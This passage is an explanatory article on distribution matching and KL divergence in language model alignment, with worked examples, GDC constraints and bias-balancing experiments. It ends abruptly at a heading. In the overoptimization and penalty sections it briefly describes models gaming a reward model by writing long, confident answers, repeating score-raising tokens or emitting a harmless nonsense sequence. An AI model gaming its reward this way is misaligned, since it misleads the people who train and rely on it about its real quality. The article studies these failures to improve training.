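# Forward KL and distribution matching in language model alignment

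## Language models, reward models and KL divergence

A language model assigns probabilities to texts and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently, but some of its output is false, offensive or useless. Developers use a second phase of training, called alignment, to change that, and they can set its goal in two ways. One is to score each output and train the model to score as high as possible. The other is to specify the probability distribution over outputs that the model should have and fit the model to it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) calls the first approach reward maximization and the second distribution matching.

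Scores and distributions differ most clearly when a goal concerns many outputs together. For example, a developer may want half of a model's short biographies to mention a woman. No single biography meets or violates that goal, so a developer can express it as a distribution but not as a score for single biographies. A distribution also specifies how often the model should give each of several good answers, which a score that only separates right from wrong does not.

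### The probability of a whole text

Today's language models are mostly autoregressive: they produce a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

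π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. When the prompt is fixed, the notation can omit it, with π(y) for the model in training and a(y) for the base model.

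Drawing a sample from a language model takes little compute, as does calculating the probability of a given text, but summing over all possible texts is infeasible. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 at 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token answers. Any average over all outputs therefore has to be estimated from a sample, and much of the technical difficulty in distribution matching concerns which distribution the sample came from.

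### Reward models, verifiers and the penalized objective

A score for an answer usually comes from one of two sources. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training data consist of human comparisons: labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the usual formulation, which Zeng and colleagues trace back to older models of how people tell sensory stimuli apart and choose between means of urban transport, the probability that a labeller prefers answer y to answer y′ is

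σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If y scores one point higher than the other response, labellers should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. The scores reflect what labellers picked under the conditions of data collection, which may differ from what users want later.

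A verifier is a simpler signal, a test v(y) that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean as its verifier, a proof assistant that automatically checks formal mathematical proofs. A verifier avoids the inconsistency of human preferences, but it exists only for tasks where somebody can write the test.

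Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the language model against a reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts a verifier in its place. Compared with classical reinforcement learning the setting is plain. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, one prompt and one finished answer make up a complete episode, and the score belongs to the answer as a whole. Training also starts from a capable model, where a classical learner starts from random behaviour, so it can do damage. The standard objective takes account of this:

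J(π) = (average of r(y) over answers y sampled from π) − β KL(π‖a)

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, as measured by the KL divergence (defined below). The coefficient β weights this penalty against the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. For a single answer y, the quantity to maximize is r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y)). The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty is also a sum over tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually spread the penalty across the tokens and apply the reward-model score at the end of the answer.

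Without the penalty, the objective does not refer to the base model. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward for avoiding toxic language, which a model can satisfy by always producing the same nonsensical but harmless sequence. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work with verifiable rewards nevertheless drops the penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

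### KL divergence and its two directions

Three quantities from information theory are enough for what follows. The entropy of a distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The cross-entropy of p and π is the average of −log π(y) when the outputs come from p. It is large when outputs that are common under p are improbable under π:

CE(p, π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between them:

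KL(p‖π) = CE(p, π) − H(p) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/π(y))

All the sums run over every possible output. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to something the first can produce. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters.

Take a question with two equally good answers, so that the target p gives each of them 0.5, and a model π that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms:

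KL(p‖π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(π‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The gap widens as the model gives the second answer less probability. At 0.99 and 0.01, KL(p‖π) is about 1.61 and KL(π‖p) is about 0.64. If the model gives the second answer zero probability, KL(p‖π) becomes infinite, while KL(π‖p) reaches only log 2, about 0.69. This is why KL(p‖π) is commonly described as mass-covering.

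Forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), puts the target p first, and reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p), puts the model π first. *FlowCPO* (2026), which studies a different class of generative model, uses the same convention and attributes the difference between the two entirely to which distribution the average is taken over. Forward KL weights errors by the target's probabilities, whereas reverse KL weights them by the model's, so parts of the target that the model rarely samples count for little. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) accepts that forward KL would cover the target but describes the required sampling as intractable, and uses a different loss. The main distribution matching methods sample from another distribution and reweight the samples.

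Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) point out in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that lowering the cross-entropy to p also lowers KL(p‖π) by the same amount, because the entropy H(p) does not depend on the model. Ordinary training on example texts also lowers a cross-entropy, with the source of the examples in place of p. In distribution matching, p is defined by a formula, and there is no existing set of samples from it to train on.

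The literature does not use "forward" and "reverse" consistently. Khalifa and colleagues, whose paper introduced generation with distributional control (GDC), write "forward KL" in the caption of their first figure for KL(p, a), the distance of the target from the base model. In their account of the experiments, forward KL is KL(p‖π) and reverse KL is KL(π‖a), which is again a distance from the base model. Zeng and colleagues call the penalty KL(π‖a) forward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the same penalty reverse and uses "forward" for KL(a‖π). It also reports that the reverse penalty worked better for mathematical reasoning on a small model. That finding compares two ways of staying near the base model, without a separate target, so it has little bearing on whether to fit a target by forward KL. It is safer to ignore the adjective, read the order of the arguments, and check whether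 the other distribution is a target or the base model.

### Overoptimization and lost diversity

Two failures of reward maximization motivate an alternative. The first is overoptimization. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert writes that real quality typically rises with the measured reward for a while, then falls as the measured reward keeps rising. The language model may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that raise the score.

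The second failure, loss of diversity, can occur even when the score is correct. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, using the Lean verifier to score proofs and no KL penalty. The trained model did much better than the starting model when each had one attempt per theorem, but worse when each had sixteen. On one theorem they examined more closely, the trained model produced the same proof sixteen times.

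In a small example, a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only A is wrong, so a verifier returns 0 for A and 1 for the others, and the base model is right half the time. The table compares the base model with three models that never answer A.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL(π‖a) | J(π) at β = 0.1 |
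|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.204 | 0.880 |
| B, C and D equally often | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| B, C and D in their old proportions | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The last three models have the same average reward, as does any other model that divides all its probability among B, C and D. A model that produces only one of the three correct answers therefore scores as well as one that produces all three. Dymetman starts his analysis from the fact that, with a yes-or-no reward, infinitely many distributions reach the maximum average reward.

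The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the model that keeps the old proportions, but only by a small margin. Moving from the base model to "always B" raises the objective by 0.38, and restoring C and D to their old proportions adds only another 0.05. Most of the available gain therefore comes from removing A, whether or not the model keeps C and D. The additional 0.05 is proportional to β and disappears at β = 0.

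### Origins of the approach

Distribution matching by forward KL began with *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019). They had a formula that defined a distribution by scoring every sequence, but they could not sample from it directly. They observed that maximizing the score as a reward would put nearly all the probability on a few sequences, so they fitted an autoregressive model to the whole distribution instead. They named their update the distributional policy gradient and tested it on artificial strings of thirty binary digits containing a fixed pattern. Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, and added a way to derive the target from a list of constraints, producing the method called GDC. Korbak and colleagues then worked out how the approach relates to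 KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which fits its own target by reverse KL. Later papers by Kruszewski and colleagues and by Dymetman addressed verifiable rewards and the loss of diversity in reasoning models. Marc Dymetman is an author of all five papers, and four of them came wholly or partly from Naver Labs Europe.

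## Target distributions built from constraints and rewards

Distribution matching requires a target distribution before training can begin. In GDC, a developer defines constraints by listing features of the output and the average value each should have. Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints, so GDC chooses the one closest to the base model, which changes the model no more than the constraints require.

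### Constraints on averages

A feature is a function φ(y) that assigns a number to every output, often 1 if the output has some property and 0 if it does not. Its average under a distribution is called its moment, which for a 0-or-1 feature is the share of outputs with the property. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that should always write about sports and mention a female character half the time. If φ₁ marks texts about sports and φ₂ marks texts with a female character, the developer requires a moment of 1 for φ₁ and 0.5 for φ₂.

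The sports requirement is a pointwise constraint because the average can reach 1 only if every output is about sports. The requirement about female characters is a distributional constraint, which no single text can meet or break. A list with both kinds is hybrid. Features can also take values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's score.

Let S be the set of all distributions that satisfy the constraints. The target p is the distribution c in S with the smallest KL(c‖a), where a is the base model. Developers use this divergence only to select the target. They then use the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), to fit the model π to p. If the base model gave every output the same probability, p would be the distribution in S with the largest entropy. This special case is the maximum entropy principle, which E. T. Jaynes published in 1957. It selects the least specific distribution that agrees with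 the known averages.

### Why the target has an exponential form

Theorem 1 of Khalifa and colleagues, which restates results from a tutorial by Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields, describes the solution. It assumes a finite set of outputs, a base model that gives each of them some probability, and at least one distribution that meets the constraints. There is then exactly one target, p(y) = P(y)/Z, with

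P(y) = a(y) × 1[y is allowed] × exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y))

The middle factor is 1 if at least one distribution in S gives y a positive probability and 0 otherwise, so it removes outputs that the constraints rule out altogether. The exponential factor raises or lowers the probability of the remaining outputs according to their features, with one coefficient λ per constraint. P is an energy-based model, which assigns a non-negative score to every output. These scores define a distribution but do not provide a way to sample from it. The normalizing constant Z is the sum of P over all outputs.

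The exponential form follows from minimizing KL(c‖a) under the moment constraints. At the minimum, any small shift of probability between outputs that preserves the moments and the total must leave KL(c‖a) unchanged to first order. The derivative of KL(c‖a) with respect to c(y) is log(c(y)/a(y)) + 1, so log(c(y)/a(y)) must equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Taking exponentials gives the formula, with the λ's as the weights.

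The theorem also includes the Pythagorean identity, which holds for every distribution c that meets the constraints:

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

The name comes from the resemblance to squared lengths in a right-angled triangle. KL(p‖a) is the smallest divergence from a that the constraints allow, and any other solution c diverges from a by that amount plus KL(c‖p). Subtracting KL(c‖p) from KL(c‖a) leaves the average under c of log(p(y)/a(y)), which equals the weighted sum of the moments minus log Z. Every distribution in S has the same moments, so this remainder is the same for all of them, and for p itself it is KL(p‖a). The minimizer p is unique because KL(c‖p) is positive unless c and p are identical.

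Finite coefficients suffice only if the required moments lie in the interior of the range that distributions can reach, as Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) state in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. A required share of 50% is in the interior, but 100% is on the edge, where the exponential factor alone can only approach the target as some λ grows without limit. The theorem guarantees that it can get arbitrarily close.

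### Filtering and reweighting four answers

When every constraint is pointwise, the formula becomes much simpler. Let b(y) be 1 if an output passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. An output that passes is allowed, because a distribution that always produces it meets every constraint. An output that fails cannot appear in any distribution that meets them. Among the outputs that pass, all the features equal 1, so the exponential factor is the same constant for each and disappears into Z. What is left is

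P(y) = a(y) b(y)

The filtered target p is the base model a conditioned on its output passing a test. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment in general as conditioning of this kind. The divergence KL(p‖a) is −log Z, where Z is the share of base-model outputs that pass. It is 0.69 nats if half the outputs pass and 9.2 nats if one in 10,000 passes.

The question with four possible answers, of which only A is wrong, shows both kinds of constraint. Filtering out A leaves a total probability of Z = 0.5. Dividing the remaining probabilities by Z gives a model that assigns 0.6 to B, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to D, in the same proportions as before.

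Suppose instead that a developer wants C and D together to make up half of all answers, without ruling out A. The feature is 1 for C and D. Under the base model, their combined probability is 0.2, and that of A and B is 0.8. The exponential factor must scale 0.2 up to 0.8, so exp(λ) = 4. The scores for A, B, C and D are then 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.20, with Z = 1.6.

| Constraint | A | B | C | D | KL(p‖a) |
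|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Never A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| C and D make up half | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.223 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.714 |

C is three times as likely as D in every row. No constraint distinguishes the two, so the target keeps their original ratio. A model that met the half-and-half constraint with C alone would have a KL divergence of 0.367 from the original model, compared with 0.223 for the target. By the Pythagorean identity, the difference, 0.144, equals that model's KL divergence from the target.

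Developers can add constraints one after another. Khalifa and colleagues prove that projecting the base model onto the old constraints, and then projecting the result onto the full list, gives the same target as projecting the base model onto the full list directly. The old coefficients are safe to reuse only as a starting point, because their values generally change, although Khalifa and colleagues say they can be reused directly. In the example, exp(λ) for C and D is 4 without the ban on A and 1.5 with it.

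### Finding the coefficients

For one 0-or-1 feature there is a formula. If the property has share m under the base model and should have share μ, then

exp(λ) = (μ/(1 − μ)) × ((1 − m)/m)

With several features the constraints interact, and Khalifa and colleagues find the coefficients numerically:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model. They used 20,000.
2. Give each output yⱼ the weight wⱼ = exp(λ₁φ₁(yⱼ) + … + λₖφₖ(yⱼ)), which is the ratio P(yⱼ)/a(yⱼ).
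3. Estimate the target's moments as weighted averages of the features, Σ wⱼφ(yⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.
4. Change the λ's by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between these estimates and the required values, and stop when it falls below 0.01.

The estimate in step 3 uses self-normalized importance sampling. Importance sampling weights each sample to correct an average taken over samples from the wrong distribution. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z. In the four-answer example, about 4,000 of 20,000 samples would be C or D, and at a weight of 4 they would count as much as the other 16,000. The procedure needs one batch of samples and doesn't train the language model.

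The stopping rule is loose because a squared error of 0.01 allows a single moment to be off by 0.1. A developer who required 50% could end up with a target with only 40%.

Smith and colleagues replace the squared error with a concave objective. They maximize the sum of λᵢμᵢ minus the logarithm of the exponential factor's average under the base model. The gradient is the required moments minus the moments of the current target, so it is zero exactly when the constraints hold, and concavity ensures that any such point is a global maximum. On a finite sample, however, the objective has no maximum if no reweighting of the sampled outputs reaches the required moments. This happened once there were more than 30 constraints in a simulation with a small image-style generator on a one-dimensional problem. They therefore also propose a loss without λ, which adds a penalty for missing the required moments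 to a multiple of KL(π‖a). This loss handled up to 1,000 constraints in the same simulation, but it compromises between meeting the constraints and staying near the base model.

### Balancing GPT-2's biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional constraints on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, after further training on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. According to a count they cite, 18.58% of biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, but only about 7% of the model's output was. They used the share of female pronouns to classify a biography as being about a woman, and word lists to identify its profession. They ran one experiment on gender, one on four professions at once, and four hybrid experiments that each required all the biographies to be about a single profession and half to be about women.

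| Run | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Hybrid, sports | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Hybrid, art | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
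| | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Hybrid, business | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Hybrid, science | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

(For the gender run, the paper's running text gives 35.6%, while its table and appendix give 36.7%.)

Every share moved towards its goal, and business, which started close to its goal, stayed there. But the model fell well short of the goal wherever a rare property had to become common, and science did worst in both settings.

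The shortfall could come from fitting the coefficients or from training the model on the finished target. The loose stopping rule can explain at most 10 of the 13 missing points in the gender run. It cannot explain the 20 missing points for science, whose squared error alone is about 0.04. Rare combinations also make the coefficients unreliable. If gender and profession were independent, 20,000 samples from the base model would include only about 18 female scientists.

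Training also accounts for some of the shortfall. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) repeated the female-scientist experiment with four different divergences as the training objective. Reverse KL gave the best results and forward KL the worst. Reverse KL also came closer to meeting the requirement that every text be about science, although its output was apparently less diverse. A better fit was therefore possible with the same kind of target.

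### Why a fixed reward does not state a proportion

Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with reinforcement learning only on pointwise constraints, where the feature itself can serve as the reward. No such reward exists for a proportion. Suppose a biography scores s points if it is about a woman and t points if it is not. If a fraction f of a model's biographies are about women, its average reward is f × s + (1 − f) × t. This average is linear in f, so it is either highest at 0% or 100% or the same everywhere, and no choice of s and t makes 50% the single best share. More complicated rewards do not help, because average reward is always linear in the model's probabilities. If a balanced model reaches the maximum, a model that produces only the balanced model's biographies of women reaches it too.

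A KL penalty changes this, because the divergence is not linear. Smith and colleagues point out that, once λ is known, the weighted feature λφ(y) acts as an ordinary reward in KL-penalized training. In the four-answer example, a reward of log 4 for C and D, with β = 1, makes the half-and-half target optimal. But the 4 depends on the base model. If the base model already answered C or D half the time, the same reward would raise that to 80%. The reward does not specify the target of one half, so someone must first solve for the λ that produces it.

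A numerical reward r leads to the tilted target, which is proportional to a(y) exp(r(y)/β). With the right r, this form can reproduce any target that gives every output some probability. This qualifies the claim in Korbak's thesis that distribution matching is strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback and includes it as a special case. Except for targets that exclude some outputs completely, the added generality is in how developers can state a goal, since most know the proportion they want but not the reward that would produce it.

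Another idea is to score a whole batch of outputs by how well its proportions match the target distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show why this fails with GRPO, which draws a group of answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If every answer receives the group's score, none is above average and the model learns nothing. They also tried splitting 256 answers into four groups and comparing the groups with one another, but on most of the training distributions the typical error was the same after training as before.

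What worked was a separate score for each answer:

2 × (required share of this outcome − its share among the other answers in the group)

An outcome that is too rare in the group earns a positive score, and one that is too common earns a negative score. Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave heads a probability of 0.678 when told to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. After training, it gave 0.041. A score on single outputs can therefore steer a model towards a proportion, provided the score changes as the model's own proportions change, which a fixed reward does not.

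Arabi and colleagues also trained the same model by minimizing cross-entropy to the stated probabilities, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL over the possible outcomes. This fitted the training distributions better than their method did, but the model lost 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 23 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Their method changed the two scores by only 0.1 and 1.6 points. One likely reason is that the stated probabilities do not depend on the base model, while a GDC target has a(y) as a factor and so penalizes the loss of the base model's other behavior. Their method also included a small KL penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forward KL.

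### Steering tokens and occupations

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, reduce the problem to a few probabilities. They asked models about 39 roles, 25 from British and 14 from American occupation lists, and set targets for gender, race and sentiment. They used an even split as a target for all three attributes, and also used real-world employment statistics for gender.

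Their model first produces a steering token, which stands for one value of the attribute, and then writes the answer. One part of the training loss is the forward KL divergence from the target proportions to the model's probabilities for the steering tokens. With two to five such tokens, this divergence can be computed exactly, which avoids the sampling difficulties of matching distributions over whole texts. The other part is a preference loss, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains the model to follow the token by making answers that fit it more likely and contrasting answers less likely.

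Error is the average gap between the required and observed shares, measured over 100 outputs per occupation. The table averages this error over the six combinations of attribute and target. The baselines are the untrained model, a prompt that states the desired proportions, ordinary fine-tuning on examples in those proportions, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

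| Model | Untrained | Proportions in prompt | Fine-tuning | DPO | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.102 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.324 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.319 | 0.142 | 0.307 | 0.103 |

Stating the proportions in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. Fine-tuning on a correctly balanced dataset was the strongest alternative, as expected, because it also lowers a cross-entropy to the desired distribution. DPO had an error of 0.500 on every even gender split because the model always gave the same gender. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of preference optimization to settle on one best response. That explanation seems incomplete, because with an even target each gender is preferred in half of the pairs,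 so the DPO loss alone doesn't favor either.

Results on new occupations were encouraging. After training on only the British list, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had errors on the American list of 0.078 for real-world targets and 0.050 for even targets. However, both Llama models did worse on the even targets than with fine-tuning.

These results come from direct questions, such as what gender the nurse is. When the models wrote stories about a day in a worker's life, the method barely affected gender. For the larger Qwen model, the error on evenly split British targets was 0.34 (34 percentage points from balance) both before and after training. The sentiment error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 for that model and from 0.30 to 0.13 for the smaller one. Another language model labelled the stories, so these figures include its mistakes. Calibrating the steering token is only useful if the text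 matches it, and in these long stories the gender did not. A target over whole texts, as in GDC, would count such stories as errors, but it is much harder to fit.

Jiang and colleagues report negligible damage to general abilities. Their MMLU evidence is weak because the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 27% before any training, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model's IFEval score fell from 67.6 to 65.2.

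### Incompatible constraints, faulty detectors and the choice of proportions

The theorem assumes that some distribution meets all the constraints. Developers can easily violate this assumption without noticing. In the four-answer example, no distribution can give B or C in 70% of answers and D in 40%, because the shares add up to more than 100%. The fitting procedure would still return coefficients. The best compromise is 65% and 35%, with a squared error of 0.005. This is below the threshold of 0.01 that Khalifa and colleagues used, so the procedure would stop as if it had succeeded.

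A constraint can also be satisfiable in principle but not in practice. If a property occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 20,000 will usually contain no example of it, and no value of λ can give weight to outputs that are not in the sample.

Detector errors distort the target distribution more than the error rates suggest. Suppose a detector recognizes 80% of biographies about women and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the base model's biographies, 7.4% are about women, so the detector flags about 15% of all texts, and only 39% of the flagged texts are about women. Reweighting makes flagged texts more common but doesn't change the share of them that are about women. A target with 50% flagged texts would therefore have only about 20% about women, although the same detector would still measure the share as 50%.

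The biography experiments relied on rough detectors of this sort. One generated text in the paper's appendix describes "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then uses "he". A rule that counts pronouns would classify this person as male. The science word list includes "student", and the list for business and politics includes "queen" and "king".

Sometimes the feature is a contested judgement. Go and colleagues used a classifier that scores how favourably a text speaks of a group. Texts from prompts about Muslims averaged 0.385 and texts from prompts about Christians averaged 0.568, so Go and colleagues set 0.568 as the required average for Muslims. Training reduced the gap, raising the ratio of the Muslim average to the Christian average from 0.677 to 0.801, averaged across the divergences. Readers might not find the texts fairer if the classifier scores the two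 groups by different standards.

Even a perfect detector leaves other imbalances in place. For a 0-or-1 feature, the target keeps the base model's proportions within each group. If the base model mostly writes about women as actresses, a target with 50% women will contain more actresses but few additional female engineers. Correcting this requires more constraints, such as a gender balance for each profession, and each one makes the coefficients harder to estimate.

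The mathematics does not determine what the proportions should be. For biographies, a developer could defend either the 18.58% found on Wikipedia or an even split. Jiang and colleagues found that untrained models often exaggerate real imbalances. For example, 21% of American software developers are women, but in an untrained model's output the figure was 8%. Matching the real figure would correct the exaggeration but still reproduce the underlying inequality. Jiang and colleagues consider real-world proportions essential where accurate statistics matter, as in medical diagnosis, but warn that they can reinforce inequality elsewhere. They leave the decision to whoever builds the application.

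## Where KL divergence enters reward maximization

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a target distribution, which the reward, the base model and the coefficient β define implicitly. Maximizing the penalized objective fits the model to this target by minimizing reverse KL.

### From penalized reward to a divergence

Written as a sum over all outputs, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y))]

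Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (a(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator is an energy-based model, P(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β). Its sum over all outputs is Z, and p(y) = P(y)/Z is the tilted target. Replacing P(y) with Z p(y), and using the fact that the model's probabilities add up to 1, gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p)

Neither β nor Z depends on the model, so any change that raises J lowers KL(π‖p). Korbak and colleagues state this as a theorem in two parts. Within any family of models, including one too limited to represent p, the model with the highest J has the smallest KL(π‖p). Among all possible distributions, p itself has the highest J.

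The penalized reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y)) depends on the model π, so the gradient of its average has an extra term, −β times the average of ∇log π(y) under π. This term is zero because probabilities sum to 1. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can therefore treat the penalized reward as a fixed score at each update.

In the question with four answers, only A is wrong. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the base probability of each correct answer by exp(2), about 7.39, and leaves A's unchanged. The resulting scores for A, B, C and D are 0.50, 2.22, 1.11 and 0.37. Dividing them by Z, which is 4.19, gives target probabilities of 0.12, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09. We can check the identity on the filtered model, which never answers A. Its average reward is 1 and its divergence from the base model is 0.693, so J = 1 − 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.653. The identity gives the same value, since β log Z is 0.717, the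 filtered model's divergence from the target p is 0.127, and 0.717 − 0.5 × 0.127 = 0.653.

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and A has a probability of only 0.00005. As β goes to 0, A's probability goes to 0 while B, C and D stay in the ratio 6:3:1, so the tilted target tends to the filtered target. How small β has to be for the two to be close depends on the base model. If only one base output in 10,000 passes the test, 31% of outputs from the tilted target at β = 0.1 still fail it. With graded rewards, the limit is the base model restricted to the outputs with the highest score, and there may be only one such output.

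The proof assumes that the reward enters the objective as a plain average, but GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. For yes-or-no rewards and large groups, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √s instead of s, where s is the share of correct answers. The slope of that function grows without limit as s approaches 1. With this objective and the same penalty at β = 0.5, the optimum in the four-answer example would give A zero probability.

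Implementations also tend to penalize each token separately, which ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. The method in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* accounts for this effect. When it replaced the usual token penalty, a 30-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, within sixteen attempts rose from 51% to 64%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the chance fell from 47% to 41%. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization made training collapse for all three models in the study.

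### The base model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted target p as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model a as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Dividing the identity by β gives J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π‖p), which can never exceed log Z. J(π)/β is therefore an evidence lower bound, and maximizing it to approximate the posterior is variational inference.

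On this reading, β sets the weight of the evidence. For a reward model trained on comparisons, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that a labeller prefers y to y′, and the tilt raises these odds to the power 1/β. One extra point of reward means odds of 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, so a small β turns a mild preference into near certainty. Bayes' rule does not determine β, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on such settings.

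In experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖a) during training. Tilted targets follow this rule exactly if the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The tilt then raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 KL). This may not explain the experiments, because the model need not match a tilted target at each point in training.

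Without the penalty, the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring text, or divides it in any way among texts that tie for the top score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that neither poor exploration nor a faulty reward causes this. The optimum would still be degenerate if the learner sampled every possible text equally often and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

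A single best output may sometimes be enough. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* acknowledges that this is arguably true for translation and summarization, but replies that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, one participant considers models that query a search engine or talk with a person. Such a model has a separate distribution for each situation, and a developer arguably wants one best action in each.

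Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that KL minimization rather than reward maximization explains why the penalized objective works. They argue that reward maximization alone leads to degeneration, whereas GDC gets comparable results by minimizing a divergence, without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. The claim about degeneration is too strong for current training, which usually stops far short of the optimum. For example, the theorem-proving model that Kruszewski and colleagues trained without a penalty lost diversity but became much better on single attempts.

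Their distinction between choosing a target and approximating it holds up better, because a developer can choose a bad target or approximate a good one badly, and these problems have different remedies. Choosing a target also doesn't determine how to approximate it. Reinforcement learning fits the tilted target by minimizing reverse KL, but one could also minimize forward KL or draw samples from the target without training anything.

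### A penalty in the other direction

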